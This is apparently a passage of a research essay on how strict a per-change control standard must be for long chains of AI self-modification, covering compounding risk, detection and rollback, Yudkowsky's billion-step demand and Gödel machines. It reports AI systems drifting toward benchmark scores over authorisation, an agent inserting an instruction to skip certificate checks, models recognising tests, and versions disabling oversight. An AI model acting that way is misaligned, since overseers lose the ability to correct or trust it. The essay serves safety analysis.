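# How tight a control standard must be for long chains of AI self-modification

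## Self-modification chains and how small risks add up

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system improves itself or builds a more capable successor, and the improved system then does the same. The idea was long theoretical, but AI developers now hand much of their coding and some of their research to their own models. In *Automating AI Research*, Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, estimated a chance of about 60% that an AI system could build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. He also warned that present alignment techniques, the methods that make a system pursue what its developers intend, may fail once systems become much smarter than their supervisors.

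A developer who accepts one change to a self-modifying AI system can study that change. But over a thousand or a billion changes, each built on the one before, a risk too small to notice in any single change can add up to a large one. How strict must the requirement on each change be for people to keep control through the last one?

### Chains, control and standards

A chain of self-modification is a sequence of versions of an AI system in which each version makes, or helps to make, the next. A change can alter the program code, the weights (the learned numbers inside a neural network), the training procedure, or the evaluator (the test used to decide whether a change counts as an improvement). Building a successor from scratch is also a link in the chain. People take part in some links more than in others. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving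 AI*, use the term "loop closure" for the extent to which a system sets its own tasks, gathers feedback, and selects and commits updates without outside intervention.

Changes also differ in depth. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, separate three layers: the policy h, which governs how the system does its tasks; the inductive bias B, which governs how it learns that policy; and the update function U, which governs how B changes. With E for new experience, F for feedback and A for the learning process, one cycle runs

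hₜ₊₁ = A(hₜ, Eₜ₊₁; Bₜ)

(Bₜ₊₁, Uₜ₊₁) = Uₜ(Bₜ, hₜ₊₁, Fₜ₊₁)

U appears on both sides of the second line, so the procedure for making changes can change itself. Pu and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that keeps submitting untested patches. It can add an instruction to run the tests first, which changes h. It can revise the rule that selects its training examples, which changes B. Or it can replace the procedure that writes such rules, which changes U. For instance, it might search over several candidates instead of making one adjustment based on failure counts. A bad change to h spoils behaviour, but a bad change to U affects how the system generates and evaluates every later change, so the risk at step 400 depends on how the first 399 steps changed U. Pu and colleagues reserve the term recursive self-improvement for systems that change U. The definition of a self-modification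 chain above also covers systems that only rewrite their own prompts or retrain their weights.

Human control means that people can still inspect the system, stop it, correct it, and roll it back to an earlier version. This is separate from good behaviour. A version can write poor code under working supervision and still be under control, but it is no longer under control once it disables its off switch, even if its code is excellent. A control standard is the requirement that a proposed change must meet before adoption. It specifies what to check, who checks it, and how much error to allow.

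### The base case and the induction step

In 2025 the alignment researcher Leo Gao split the problem into two parts, like a proof by induction. The base case is that the first AI system in the chain is aligned. The induction step is that each system can create its successor and align it. Gao applied this split only to a scenario in which the systems that start the chain arrive soon and look much like current models, and he called that a huge assumption. Under that assumption, he thought the base case was already satisfied or not very hard to satisfy, since current models mostly try to do what people ask, even if they sometimes lie or flatter. After the first system, the alignment of version n depends on how well version n − 1 can align it rather than on human skill at alignment.

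The base case is less secure than it looks. AI systems already know when someone is testing them, as Clark notes, so good conduct in a test may say little about conduct elsewhere. But the induction step is where the length of the chain comes in. In mathematics an induction step holds without exception, and a true base case then carries the result to every later number. An engineer gets something weaker: each system aligns its successor with some probability short of one. Write q for the chance that the base case is false, and p₁, p₂ and so on for the chance that each later step fails, given that everything before it held. The chance that the whole chain holds is then

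(1 − q)(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

This product includes the base case once and the induction step n times. A system can build several successors at once, so n may be larger than it seems. If one bad branch is enough to lose control, n is the total number of changes across all branches.

### Repeating a constant risk

Set the base case aside for now and suppose that every step carries the same per-step failure probability p, the chance that a given change causes a loss of control if none has occurred before it. The first change goes well with probability 1 − p. Given that it did, the second goes well with probability 1 − p, so both go well with probability (1 − p)², and n changes in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The cumulative risk, the chance that at least one change in the chain causes a loss of control, is what remains:

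cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

This derivation holds only if p is the same at every step, which is a strong assumption. The steps don't have to be independent, because p is already conditional on no earlier failure.

Expanding 1 − (1 − p)^n gives np − n(n − 1)p²/2 + …, so the cumulative risk is about np when np is small, and it never exceeds np. At np = 1%, the approximation is too high by about 1/200 of its value. At np = 1, it is no longer useful, because it gives 100% when the true risk is about 63% for a long chain.

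| Number of changes | Largest p that keeps cumulative risk at 1% | Cumulative risk if p is 1 in 1,000 | Cumulative risk if p is 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 4.9% | 0.005% |
| 500 | 1 in 50,000 | 39.4% | 0.05% |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | practically 100% | 63% |
| 1 billion | 1 in 100 billion | practically 100% | practically 100% |

The bottom row uses the chain length from a 2013 demand. Spreading a total risk of 1% over a billion steps leaves 0.01/10⁹ for each, so p must be about 10⁻¹¹. For 500 steps, the limit on p is two million times higher. Any claim about how tight a control standard must be therefore depends on the assumed length of the chain, and people who disagree about the standard may only be imagining chains of different lengths.

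### Risks that shrink along the chain

If each step has the same nonzero chance p of failure, the chance of completing n steps without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This goes to zero as n grows, so failure is certain in the limit. A smaller p only delays the first failure, which takes 1/p steps on average, or a hundred billion steps when p is 10⁻¹¹.

A chain can have a nonzero chance of getting through every step, however long it runs, if the risk per step falls fast enough. If the risks are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on, they shrink towards zero, but the chance of getting through n steps is 1/(n + 1), which also shrinks towards zero. If the risks are the squares of these, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, 1/25 and so on, the chance of getting through every step of an endless chain is exactly one half.

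An endless chain of self-modifications can have a positive chance of surviving only if the risks of its steps have a finite sum. Since 1 − x is never more than e⁻ˣ, the chance of surviving the chain is at most e raised to minus the sum of the risks, which goes to zero if that sum grows without bound. If the sum is finite, the risks remaining after some step add up to less than one half, so the chance of failure from there on is also below one half. Only finitely many steps come before that point, so if each of their risks is below 1, the chance of surviving them is positive, and so is the chance of surviving the whole chain. A developer can therefore set a risk budget, a fixed total of allowed error to divide among the steps. For example, risks of 0.5% for the first change, 0.25% for the second, 0.125% for the third and so on never add up to more than 1%.

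The limit can mislead in the other direction. Suppose the risk at step i is 0.001/i. The sum of these risks grows without bound, so failure is eventually certain, but over the first billion steps they add up to only about 2.1%. Any real chain ends, so the sum over its steps matters more than whether the infinite sum converges.

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* gives a reason for some optimism that real risks would shrink: each system has to align only a slightly more capable successor, not one vastly smarter than itself, so the task need not become much harder from one generation to the next. Systems might also invent better tools for looking inside other systems. The small gaps alone support only a p that stays roughly level, and a chain with a level p fails in the long run. Better tools could make p fall, but how fast it would fall is an empirical question that the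 argument leaves open.

### Clark's 99.9% and its two meanings

The best-known worked example is Clark's, from May 2026. He calculates that an alignment technique that is 99.9% accurate, applied repeatedly, would be 95.12% accurate after 50 generations and 60.5% after 500 (the second figure should be 60.6%). He concludes that things can go wrong quickly unless a technique is "100% accurate" and has a theoretical basis for staying accurate with smarter systems.

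The arithmetic is 0.999ⁿ, and it fits two quite different situations.

On the failure reading, each generation has a 0.1% chance of a total loss of control and is otherwise perfect. Out of a thousand such chains, about 606 would be fully intact after 500 generations and the other 394 would be lost. On the fidelity reading, each generation preserves 99.9% of what remained of the intended goals, so after 500 generations all thousand chains would retain about 61% and none would be fully intact. Clark's wording leans towards the fidelity reading, because it describes the accuracy itself as declining. However, the multiplication strictly holds only on the failure reading, since successive distortions of a goal may not multiply in this way.

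The two readings call for different standards. Against sudden failure, the standard has to cap a probability. Watching a chain gives little help in setting that cap, because at a 0.1% risk per generation, 95% of chains get through 50 generations without a failure. Against drift, the gradual change in goals or behaviour over many modifications, the standard has to cap the distance from the original system, because a comparison with the previous version will show a harmless 0.1% change every time. *SAHOO (2026)*, which proposes safeguards for recursive self-improvement, describes how a system can end up far from its objectives even though no single cycle violates the alignment requirements. If control needs at least 90% fidelity to the original, Clark's chain falls below that level at generation 106, although the change in that generation is no larger than in any other.

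Drift is the easier problem in one respect, because it leaves evidence. A 5% loss at generation 50 may be measurable, and a developer who can restore the original standard every 50 generations keeps the system from falling below 95%. How fast drift accumulates depends on its direction. If the errors point in random directions, they partly cancel, and the typical distance from the original standard grows with the square root of the number of steps, so 500 steps of 0.1% come to about 2.2%. A million such steps would still add up to 100%. If the errors all point the same way, the 500 steps come to 50%, or 39% with compounding. There is reason to expect a common direction, because some process selects the changes. Gong and colleagues describe "intent drift", in which successive updates favour task completion or benchmark scores at the expense of authorisation and reliability. A selection rule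 slightly biased towards such updates will have that bias at every step.

Drift can also start from safe training data. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation (2026)* reports that aligned models became misaligned when researchers repeatedly trained them on their own outputs, beginning with safe ones. The result covers two model families, with models of up to 32 billion parameters.

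A finite chain does not need the 100% that Clark demands. If the percentage is each generation's chance of avoiding failure, 99.998% keeps the total risk at about 1% over 500 generations. His other condition, a reason to believe that the figure will hold for smarter systems, is harder to meet. Without such a reason, 99.998% measured on today's model is weak evidence about generation 300.

### Failures with a shared cause

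Whether small risks add up depends on where they come from. Suppose reviewers correctly judge that any given change has a 0.1% chance of causing a loss of control. If each change carries that risk even when every earlier change was safe and every shared assumption holds, the failures are conditionally independent, and 500 changes carry a cumulative risk of 39.4%. But the whole 0.1% might instead be the chance that one assumption behind all the changes is false, such as the assumption that the evaluator measures what its designers think it measures. In that case either all 500 changes are safe or none is, so the cumulative risk is 0.1%, as it would be for a billion changes.

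This is common-cause failure, and a false base case in Leo Gao's sense is one instance of it. With q for the chance that a shared assumption is false, and r for the fresh risk at each step when it is true, the cumulative risk of a chain that a false assumption would doom is

q + (1 − q)(1 − (1 − r)ⁿ)

The first term does not depend on n or on anything the developer does to reduce r. If q is 5%, the total stays above 5% even if the developer reduces r to 10⁻¹¹, so an extremely strict per-step standard can leave a large risk unchanged. Anyone who quotes a very small per-step number should also account for q.

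Some assumptions, if false, would fail early in the chain, so each clean step is evidence that they are true. Others can fail late and without warning. Reviewers may understand the changes put before them for 400 steps, then fail to understand the 401st because the system has outgrown them. Clark's worry that alignment techniques may break under much smarter systems is about this kind of failure.

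A fault that appears in several descendants may have come from a common ancestor, or each descendant may have picked it up separately from the same bad data. Gong and colleagues point out that similarity alone does not establish transmission, and that an investigator needs records of where each component came from and separate tests of each descendant. One proposed defence is deliberate variety. *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* considers a chain of AI simulations of a trusted researcher and responds to the objection that errors compound from one link to the next. It argues that the simulations would be looking out for errors and could keep a diverse population of copies, likely to break in slightly different ways. Disagreement among the copies would then expose a fault. However, copies of one original share a good deal, which limits how well this defence can work.

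### Catching failures and undoing them

So far every failure has been final. If overseers catch a fraction d of failures and reverse them in time, only the rest do lasting harm, and the effective per-step rate falls from p to

p(1 − d)

At Clark's 0.1% failure risk per generation, catching 90% of failures cuts the cumulative risk over 500 generations from 39.4% to 4.9%, and catching 98% cuts it to 1%. To keep the risk at 1% over a billion steps, overseers could miss no more than one failure in a hundred million. Detection therefore helps short chains a great deal, but very long chains need it to be nearly perfect. If the failure risk per step (p) and the detection rate (d) are constant and d is below 1, the probability of failure still approaches 1 as the chain grows.

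The simple formula, p(1 − d), gives the risk per attempt. If the system tries again after each rollback, the risk per adopted change is higher, at p(1 − d)/(1 − pd), because every rejected attempt leads to another that might be bad and go undetected. The difference is negligible at p = 0.1%, but at p = 50% and d = 90% the risk is 9.1% rather than 5%. A process that rejects many bad candidates and keeps trying is therefore more dangerous than its detection rate suggests.

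Two checks that each catch 90% of failures will together catch 99% only if their misses are independent. If both miss the same 10%, the second check adds nothing. This is another case of common-cause failure, here within the safeguard itself. Pu and colleagues cite work showing that it occurs among AI reviewers, where correlated errors limit the value of additional judges.

The value of d can also change along the chain. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models (2026)* uses the term "oversight loss" for the failure of human or automated supervisors to reliably detect, constrain or reverse harmful behaviour as a self-improving system grows more capable. In the formula, oversight loss means that d falls as the chain goes on, so the effective rate rises back towards p. If oversight instead improved fast enough that the probabilities of a missed failure at each step had a finite sum, there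 would be a positive chance of never losing control, even with a constant p.

To correct a failure in time, overseers have to find it before it disables the tools for finding it, and then undo everything that came from it. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment with a system in which one AI agent rewrites both another agent and its own improvement procedure. Test tasks that used self-signed security certificates led the rewriting agent to add a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after the experimenters switched to a clean benchmark. In the run they tested, the instruction disappeared when the benchmark explicitly penalised the flaw. Removing the source of a failure, then, does not reverse it. An effective correction has to reach every memory, merged set of weights and delegated process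 that carries the fault, and irreversible effects outside the system need some other remedy.

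## The 2013 demand for a billion modifications without independent risk

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, set out this standard in a 2013 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. The post introduced a draft paper on agents that approve the construction of agents much like themselves. He wrote that the total probability of catastrophic failure should not have a "significant conditionally independent component" at each self-modification. In the comments, he specified a chain of a billion self-modifications.

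The wording allows for common-cause failure. Yudkowsky accepts some chance that an assumption behind the whole chain is false, but not a significant independent chance of disaster at each modification.

### An earlier version with a million changes

MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, had published a version of the demand three years earlier. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) wrote that a self-modifying AI may need to make a million consecutive code changes without any of them having a catastrophic effect.

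Yudkowsky and colleagues based this on a distinction between what an agent tries to do and what it achieves. Someone inspecting Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could not have told that it would beat Garry Kasparov, but might have seen that it searched for winning positions rather than losing ones. An agent whose tactic fails can update its model of the world and try again, but one that has damaged its own aims may no longer want to repair them. They therefore looked for strong guarantees about an agent's aims and accepted uncertainty about its tactics.

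Both chain lengths look like round numbers for "very many" rather than estimates. Taken literally, the move from a million modifications to a billion makes the demand a thousand times stricter. The 2013 version is more lenient about shared risk, though. Yudkowsky asked only that the modifications carry no significant independent risk, whereas the 2010 version required that no modification be catastrophic.

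### Why shared axioms may carry risk

A mathematical proof shows why the source of a risk matters. Suppose that someone derives n theorems from one set of axioms, and that every derivation is valid. If the axioms are true, all n theorems are true, so

P(all n theorems are true) ≥ P(the axioms are true)

This bound does not depend on the number of theorems. If the axioms have a 95% chance of being true, a thousand theorems have at least a 95% chance of all being true, and so do a billion. By contrast, if someone draws a thousand conclusions separately from test results, each with an independent 0.1% chance of error, the chance that all of them are right is about 37%.

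This is what Yudkowsky meant when he wrote that proofs are as strong as their axioms. In a self-modifying system, the i-th theorem would state that the i-th change keeps some vital property, such as the system's goal. The axioms would describe the hardware, the meaning of the code and the property itself. *Tiling Agents*, a LessWrong reference page, similarly describes trust between successive agents as coming from a formal proof that a later agent's conclusions will be true, if all the agents share the same axioms in a deterministic system.

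Shared risk is also preferable for a practical reason, since people can examine a short list of axioms for years before the first change but can't examine a billion changes. However, a false axiom can invalidate every proof at once, and checking the proofs would not reveal it. Yudkowsky's demand sets no limit on the probability of a false axiom, so it is at most one part of an adequate control standard, which also needs a separate limit on the shared risk.

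He suggested something like mathematical reasoning for certain types of modification, during some stages of development, but did not present it as a route to certainty. His concern was with modifications that can cause catastrophic failure, such as changes to code that affects how the system represents or interprets its goals. He considered statistical testing unsuitable for these, and gave the example of an evolutionary algorithm that scores candidates by their average fitness on a set of test problems.

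That restriction could greatly shorten the relevant chain. If only one change in a thousand touches the goals, a billion changes contain a million dangerous ones. But it depends on a system that stores its goals separately. A neural network has no separate block of code for its goals, so a developer can't easily tell which updates to the weights leave them unchanged. Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in machine learning, made a related complaint in the comments that MIRI was treating self-modification as too separate from everything else, since nearly every form of learning is a kind of self-modification.

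### Why the demand relies on computer chips

A proof about a program is only useful if the machine runs the program as written. Yudkowsky and colleagues argued that code runs in the "almost perfectly deterministic environment of a computer chip", where the same instructions and inputs give the same result. In 2013 Yudkowsky conceded that first-order logic, the formal language of the draft paper, poorly suits most environments outside a chip, because a chip's circuits are unusual in using energy to keep every variable in a definite state. He expected self-modification to happen in such an environment, at least at first.

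"Almost" still leaves some fresh risk, since transistors occasionally fail. Yudkowsky's answer was to prove that the whole program still works if any one instruction goes wrong. Suppose that the program runs N instructions while it makes one change, and that each goes wrong independently with probability e. If any single error can be fatal, the risk per change is about Ne. If the program survives any single error, a failure takes at least two, and the risk falls to about

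(Ne)²/2

If Ne is one in a million, this comes to 5 × 10⁻¹³ per change, or about 0.05% over a billion changes. For a program that could survive any 14 errors during the same change, the risk per change would be below 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

These tiny figures assume that hardware errors are independent. A faulty power supply can corrupt many instructions at once, so a program that can survive 14 errors may have 14,000. Independence is therefore another shared assumption, with its own chance of being false.

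Determinism is also less helpful for neural networks than it was for the systems MIRI had in mind. A chip that runs a network exactly as written will always give the same output for the same input, but this doesn't show what the network will do with a new input. To make use of the chip's reliability, a developer would need to define precisely what it means for a set of weights to preserve a goal, and have a way to prove after each update that the new weights do so.

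### What 10⁻¹⁰⁰ was meant to show

Yudkowsky had offered the billion-step formulation in reply to Steinhardt, who doubted that an AI system would need to, or could, prove its modifications safe. The argument then turned to whether statistics could give an equally strong guarantee. Yudkowsky said that he would accept a conditionally independent failure probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ per self-modification from statistical techniques "whose assumptions are true", and that he would not be picky about the source.

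A risk of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ per change is far stricter than a billion-step chain requires. Over a billion changes it adds up to 10⁻⁹¹, while a total risk of 1% would allow 10⁻¹¹ per change. The number seems to illustrate the kind of figure that logical reasoning about reliable parts can produce, rather than a threshold he had worked out. It also holds only if the assumptions behind it are true, and it does not reduce the chance that they are false.

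The offer came at the end of an exchange about testing. Yudkowsky had asked what statistical test could show a failure probability of at most 10⁻¹⁰⁰ without trying 10¹⁰⁰ examples. Steinhardt answered that statisticians can reach such extreme confidence with far fewer samples for some claims, such as the claim that the averages of two quantities differ by at most 0.01. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average strays from the true average, confirms this. If each measured difference lies between −1 and 1, about 4.6 million independent samples are enough to estimate the average difference to within 0.01, with an error probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

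However, such a test measures average performance, so a modification that works well on average but destroys the system once in ten million uses would easily pass. Ruling out rare disasters by testing alone takes more tests as the tolerated rate shrinks, which was the point of Yudkowsky's question.

Steinhardt had a better argument about structure. If an optimisation problem has no structure, statistical methods can't do better than the number of samples allows, but nobody can prove anything about the problem either. If it has enough structure to support strong proofs, he saw no reason to assume that statistical methods couldn't exploit it too. Yudkowsky did not deny this, and replied with his offer to accept 10⁻¹⁰⁰ from any source. He expected the hard part to be finding statistical assumptions that are actually true of a self-modifying AI.

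### Sinick's falling risks

Jonah Sinick, who doubted that MIRI's research was the best use of its staff, questioned whether each change has to be so safe. He pointed out that if the risks at successive changes are 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and so on, the total is under 2%. It is about 1.1%, however many changes follow, because each risk is a tenth of the previous one.

The arithmetic is right, but it relaxes the demand less than it seems to. In Sinick's sequence, the tenth change already has a risk of 10⁻¹¹, the same limit that a constant risk would have to meet over a billion changes, and the ninety-ninth reaches Yudkowsky's 10⁻¹⁰⁰. A slower decline would also work, but a billion risks that add up to 1% still average 10⁻¹¹. Early changes can be riskier only if later ones are safer, and by then the system is probably harder for people to check.

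Another commenter asked what would cause the risks to fall if they were statistically independent. Independence doesn't rule out a decline, since independent events can have any probabilities. The commenter could imagine in principle that the changes might be far apart in time, and that people or weaker AI systems might solve many problems for the self-modifying system in between. But the commenter found both the amount of outside help and the time this would require implausible, and thought it absurd that anyone could know them well enough to assign probabilities like Sinick's.

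Sinick answered with an analogy to the Chinese economy, which stagnated for a long time and later came much closer to reliable growth. He expected the "goal" of growth to become steadily more stable, and he expected AI systems to follow a similar path by default. The analogy shows that a complex system can become more stable as it develops, but it is weak support for a claim about irreversible failure. A country can recover from a recession, so it gets many chances to learn what causes recessions. An irreversible loss of control during a chain of self-modification would leave no chance to apply its lessons, although smaller failures could provide useful lessons if they resemble the large ones closely enough.

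### A score that never rises in expectation

Steinhardt proposed bounding the total risk differently. He would first try a supermartingale, a random quantity whose expected next value, given the past, is never above its present value. He described it as a process that correlates all its failures with one another, because any step towards failure is balanced in probability by a step away from it. He said such a process can give bounds over extremely long horizons even with real randomness at every step.

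Wei Dai, another participant, asked which random quantity he had in mind. Benja Fallenstein offered an interpretation using an intergalactic civilisation that controls some share of the universe's resources and can never recover if that share reaches zero. If its leader finds a strategy under which the expected share never falls, the chance of never reaching zero is at least as large as the present share. A civilisation that starts with 99% of the resources would therefore have at least a 99% chance of surviving forever. For an AI system, a measure of quality would replace the share of resources, and it would reach zero exactly when a catastrophe occurs.

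Fallenstein called this process a supermartingale. Steinhardt corrected this to submartingale, the term for a quantity whose expected value never falls. Reversing the scale, so that 1 means failure and 0 means success, would make it a supermartingale.

With the scale turned round, let Xₜ be a score between 0 and 1 after change number t, where 1 means that people have lost control. A lost chain stays lost, so the score stays at 1 once it gets there. The requirement on each change is that, whatever has happened so far,

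E[Xₜ₊₁ | history up to t] ≤ Xₜ

where E stands for the expected value. Averaging over all possible histories gives E[X₁] ≤ X₀. The same step gives E[X₂] ≤ E[X₁], and so on, so E[Xₙ] ≤ X₀ for every n. Now, Xₙ equals 1 in every history in which people have lost control by change n, and it is never negative in the others. Its expected value is therefore at least the probability of a loss:

P(loss of control by change n) ≤ E[Xₙ] ≤ X₀

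The right-hand side doesn't contain n, so the bound is the same for ten changes, a billion or an endless chain. If the score starts at 0.01, the chance of ever losing control is at most 1%.

This is a case of Ville's inequality, by which the chance of the score ever reaching any level c is at most X₀/c. If the score is frozen as soon as it reaches c, it still meets the requirement, so the same argument proves this bound. A score that starts at 0.01 has at most a 2% chance of ever reaching 0.5 and at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 0.1. The lower levels can serve as alarms. If several chains start at 0.01 and most reach 0.1, the developers should suspect that their score does not meet the requirement.

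As an example, suppose the score follows a random walk that starts at 0.01 and moves up or down by 0.001 with equal chance at each change, until it reaches 1, where control is lost, or 0, which here means permanent safety. The expected movement is zero, so the bound applies, and in this case it is exact, with 1% of chains ending in a loss of control and 99% in safety. The average chain takes 9,900 changes to end. If each change instead carried a fresh 0.1% chance of losing control, a chain would have only a 0.005% chance of getting through 9,900 changes.

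The random walk does better because its failures are concentrated in a few chains, which is what Steinhardt meant by correlated failures. A change can cause an immediate loss of control only when the score is already at 0.999, and few chains ever get near that score.

### Whether the supermartingale restates the problem

Fallenstein was not satisfied with the idea. It sounded mostly like a restatement of the original wish for a positive probability that no failure ever happens, without a way to achieve it.

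This objection is mathematically correct. For any chain whose total risk is 1%, for whatever reason, the score after each change can be the probability, given everything so far, that people will eventually lose control. This score starts at 1% and never rises in expectation, because the present estimate is the average of the possible later estimates. A score of the required kind that starts at 1% therefore exists exactly when the total risk is at most 1%.

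The method is also subject to the risk budget. The probability of ever losing control equals the expected sum of the new risks from each change, so if the total over a billion changes is 1%, those risks must still average 10⁻¹¹. A supermartingale changes only how the risks may be distributed across histories.

Steinhardt granted that martingales might in some sense be "just" a rephrasing, but he thought the rephrasing was important because it suggests approaches. One would let the system take a risk only if doing so is expected to yield information that will reduce later risks. A developer would define a potential function that combines the risk to humanity with what is known about the world and human wishes into a single number. The system could then take only actions that are not expected to raise this number, according to a probability distribution that people have reason to believe is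 well calibrated.

A small example shows what this would require. Suppose that the potential stands at 1%, and that a proposed change has a 0.1% chance of causing a loss of control. If the change goes well, the system will understand its own code better, and the potential will fall to 0.8%. The expected potential after the change is

0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.008 ≈ 0.9%

which is below 1%, so the change is acceptable. If success would reduce the potential only to 0.95%, the expected value would be about 1.05%, and the system would have to reject the change. Each fresh risk has to pay for itself in lower future risk. From a start at 1%, a developer could accept at most ten changes with a 0.1% risk each, because after the tenth the potential would be almost zero and could not fall far enough to pay for another.

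This requirement is more useful than Fallenstein's objection suggests. It concerns one change at a time, so nobody has to analyse a billion changes in advance. The score can also be rough and pessimistic, because any score that equals 1 when control is lost and never rises in expectation is at least as high as the true probability of eventual loss, which nobody can calculate. The hard part is finding a score that people can compute and knowing that it does not rise in expectation.

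### When the context shifts

Yudkowsky seconded Wei Dai's question and objected that he could not see how to start on the problem, or where the basic statistical guarantees behind a martingale would come from. He wrote that statistical testing could not provide them unless the problem was i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed), meaning that every case is a separate draw from one unchanging distribution. Otherwise, every shift in context breaks the guarantee.

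Steinhardt was not sure how to read this last point. He asked whether the later explanation had helped, and whether Yudkowsky knew that not all statistical tests need i.i.d. assumptions. He was right that some tests do not. The derivation above requires only that the expected score, given the history, does not rise, so the changes need not be independent or identically distributed.

But that condition has to hold in every new context, and evidence from the old contexts may not show that it does. Suppose that after some shift the expected score rises by a small amount δ with each change. The bound then becomes

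P(loss of control by change n) ≤ X₀ + nδ

If the score starts at 0.01 and the total may not exceed 2% over a billion changes, δ can be at most 10⁻¹¹. If δ is one in a million, the bound passes 100% before the millionth change, so it guarantees nothing. The strict requirement therefore applies to the accuracy of the score instead of the limit on each change. Unless the system has some margin of safety, Steinhardt's condition that the probabilities be "well-calibrated" would have to mean calibrated to about eleven decimal places.

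Such a margin is possible if damage builds up in small units and the system tends to repair it. Suppose that each change to a damaged system adds one unit of damage with probability 1/3 and removes one with probability 2/3, and that people lose control only at 333 units. From a single unit, the chance of reaching 333 before the damage returns to zero is

1/(2³³³ − 1)

which is less than 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Even if a new unit of damage appeared a billion times, the total risk would stay below 10⁻⁹¹. The estimate does not have to be precise, either. If the true chance of repair is 60% instead of 67%, the risk from each unit is still only about 10⁻⁵⁹. Here a statistical argument does reach the kind of number Yudkowsky said he would accept, and a moderate shift in context does not destroy it.

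This result assumes that damage builds up gradually. A single change that took the system from zero units to 333 would bypass all of the protection, and the changes that worried Yudkowsky most were of this kind, since one error in the code that interprets the goals could redirect everything the system does afterwards. A developer who relied on gradual damage would therefore need strong evidence that no single change can do that much harm. In the terms of the original demand, this would be a shared assumption, and most of the remaining risk would come from the chance that it is false.

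### What the exchange settled

The participants agreed more than their tone suggests. Yudkowsky called proof an obvious entry point and wrote that the eventual solution might not use theorems at all, although he expected it to have logic-like properties. Steinhardt disputed the need for proofs but offered the supermartingale as another way to get the same long-lasting guarantee. Their exchange supports a standard that limits the total risk over the chain and leaves the method open.

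The discussion did not produce a method for a real system. Nobody proposed a score that people could compute for an AI system, and Fallenstein acknowledged that the quality measure in the analogy was a placeholder. Nobody identified a mechanism that would make the risks fall as fast as in Sinick's example, or gave a reason to expect a guarantee from early contexts to still hold in later ones.

As a starting point, Yudkowsky could imagine proofs that a successor's algorithms try to maximise a given goal relative to beliefs that it updates by the correct rules. He was struggling to extend this to beliefs that a system updates only approximately, as any system with limited computing power must.

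## Requiring a proof before each change

Ten years before that exchange, *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) described a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. Schmidhuber named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose theorems on the limits of proof also apply to it.

### How a Gödel machine rewrites itself

The machine's program, p, starts with two parts that run in parallel. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs and repeatedly produces a candidate program, called the "switchprog", together with a proof about what would happen if the machine ran it.

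The proofs start from axioms that the designer writes into p. Hardware axioms describe how each instruction changes the machine's memory. In the paper's example, the instruction pointer of a 64-bit machine goes up by one per cycle unless the program jumps elsewhere. Other axioms cover the costs and rewards of actions, whatever the designer knows about the environment, the rules of arithmetic and probability, and the initial contents of memory, including p itself. The last group defines the utility function u, usually the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life.

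The searcher looks for one kind of statement, the target theorem:

u(switch at time t₁) > u(don't switch at time t₁)

The machine can rewrite itself only after a proof ends in such a theorem. A small routine then checks that t₁ has not yet passed. If there is time, the routine changes a stored bit from 0 to 1, waits until t₁ has passed and hands control to the switchprog, which may then overwrite all of p, including the proof searcher.

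If the machine doesn't switch now, it continues searching and may find a better rewrite. Suppose the machine now expects a total reward of 100 and a rewrite would raise this to 110. If the searcher is about to find another rewrite that would raise it to 120, not switching is worth nearly 120, so the target theorem is false and the machine should wait. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem is based on this comparison. Given the utility function and consistent axioms, starting any switchprog that the machine runs has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative.

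Schmidhuber calls such changes globally optimal, but the theorem compares a rewrite only with what the machine's own searcher might find later. It doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever find a provable rewrite, and the machine has to ignore any improvement that it can't prove, however large. The theorem also assumes only that the axioms are consistent, but they need to be true. A false axiom about the memory chips may contradict none of the others, and the machine could then prove that a harmful rewrite is useful.

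Schmidhuber argues that the first proof already guards against destructive later changes, because the utility of a rewrite includes the effects of every further rewrite it leads to. If this worked in general, a chain of any length would be as safe as its first proof.

### Why nobody has built one in full

The time the search takes is one reason no full Gödel machine exists. The initial searcher tries proof-generating programs and gives each a share of the time equal to its probability P(w), which falls exponentially with the program's length. If the right program needs f steps to produce the proof, the searcher needs about f/P(w) steps. Schmidhuber points out that the factor 1/P(w) does not grow with the difficulty of the task, but for a program of 1,000 bits it is 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹.

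He criticised earlier methods by Leonid Levin and Marcus Hutter for the same kind of fixed slowdown, which he put at far more than a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰. His machine can in principle remove its own slowdown by rewriting the searcher, but it has to use the slow searcher to find the proof for that first rewrite. He left open which useful theorems a designer should supply as extra axioms to spare the machine this work.

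A faster proof searcher would still need axioms about the environment. A designer could choose a very weak assumption, such as that some computer program could generate the machine's inputs. That may well be true, but few useful theorems about rewards follow from it. More specific assumptions allow more theorems to be proved but are more likely to be false.

### Löb's theorem

A different difficulty would remain even with unlimited computing power. Let T be a formal theory that includes ordinary arithmetic, and write □φ for the statement "T proves φ". Anyone who uses T presumably believes that whatever it proves is true, so □φ → φ looks harmless. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that T itself can hardly ever prove it:

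if T ⊢ (□φ → φ), then T ⊢ φ

where ⊢ means "proves". In words, T can prove that a proof of φ would make φ true only if T already proves φ.

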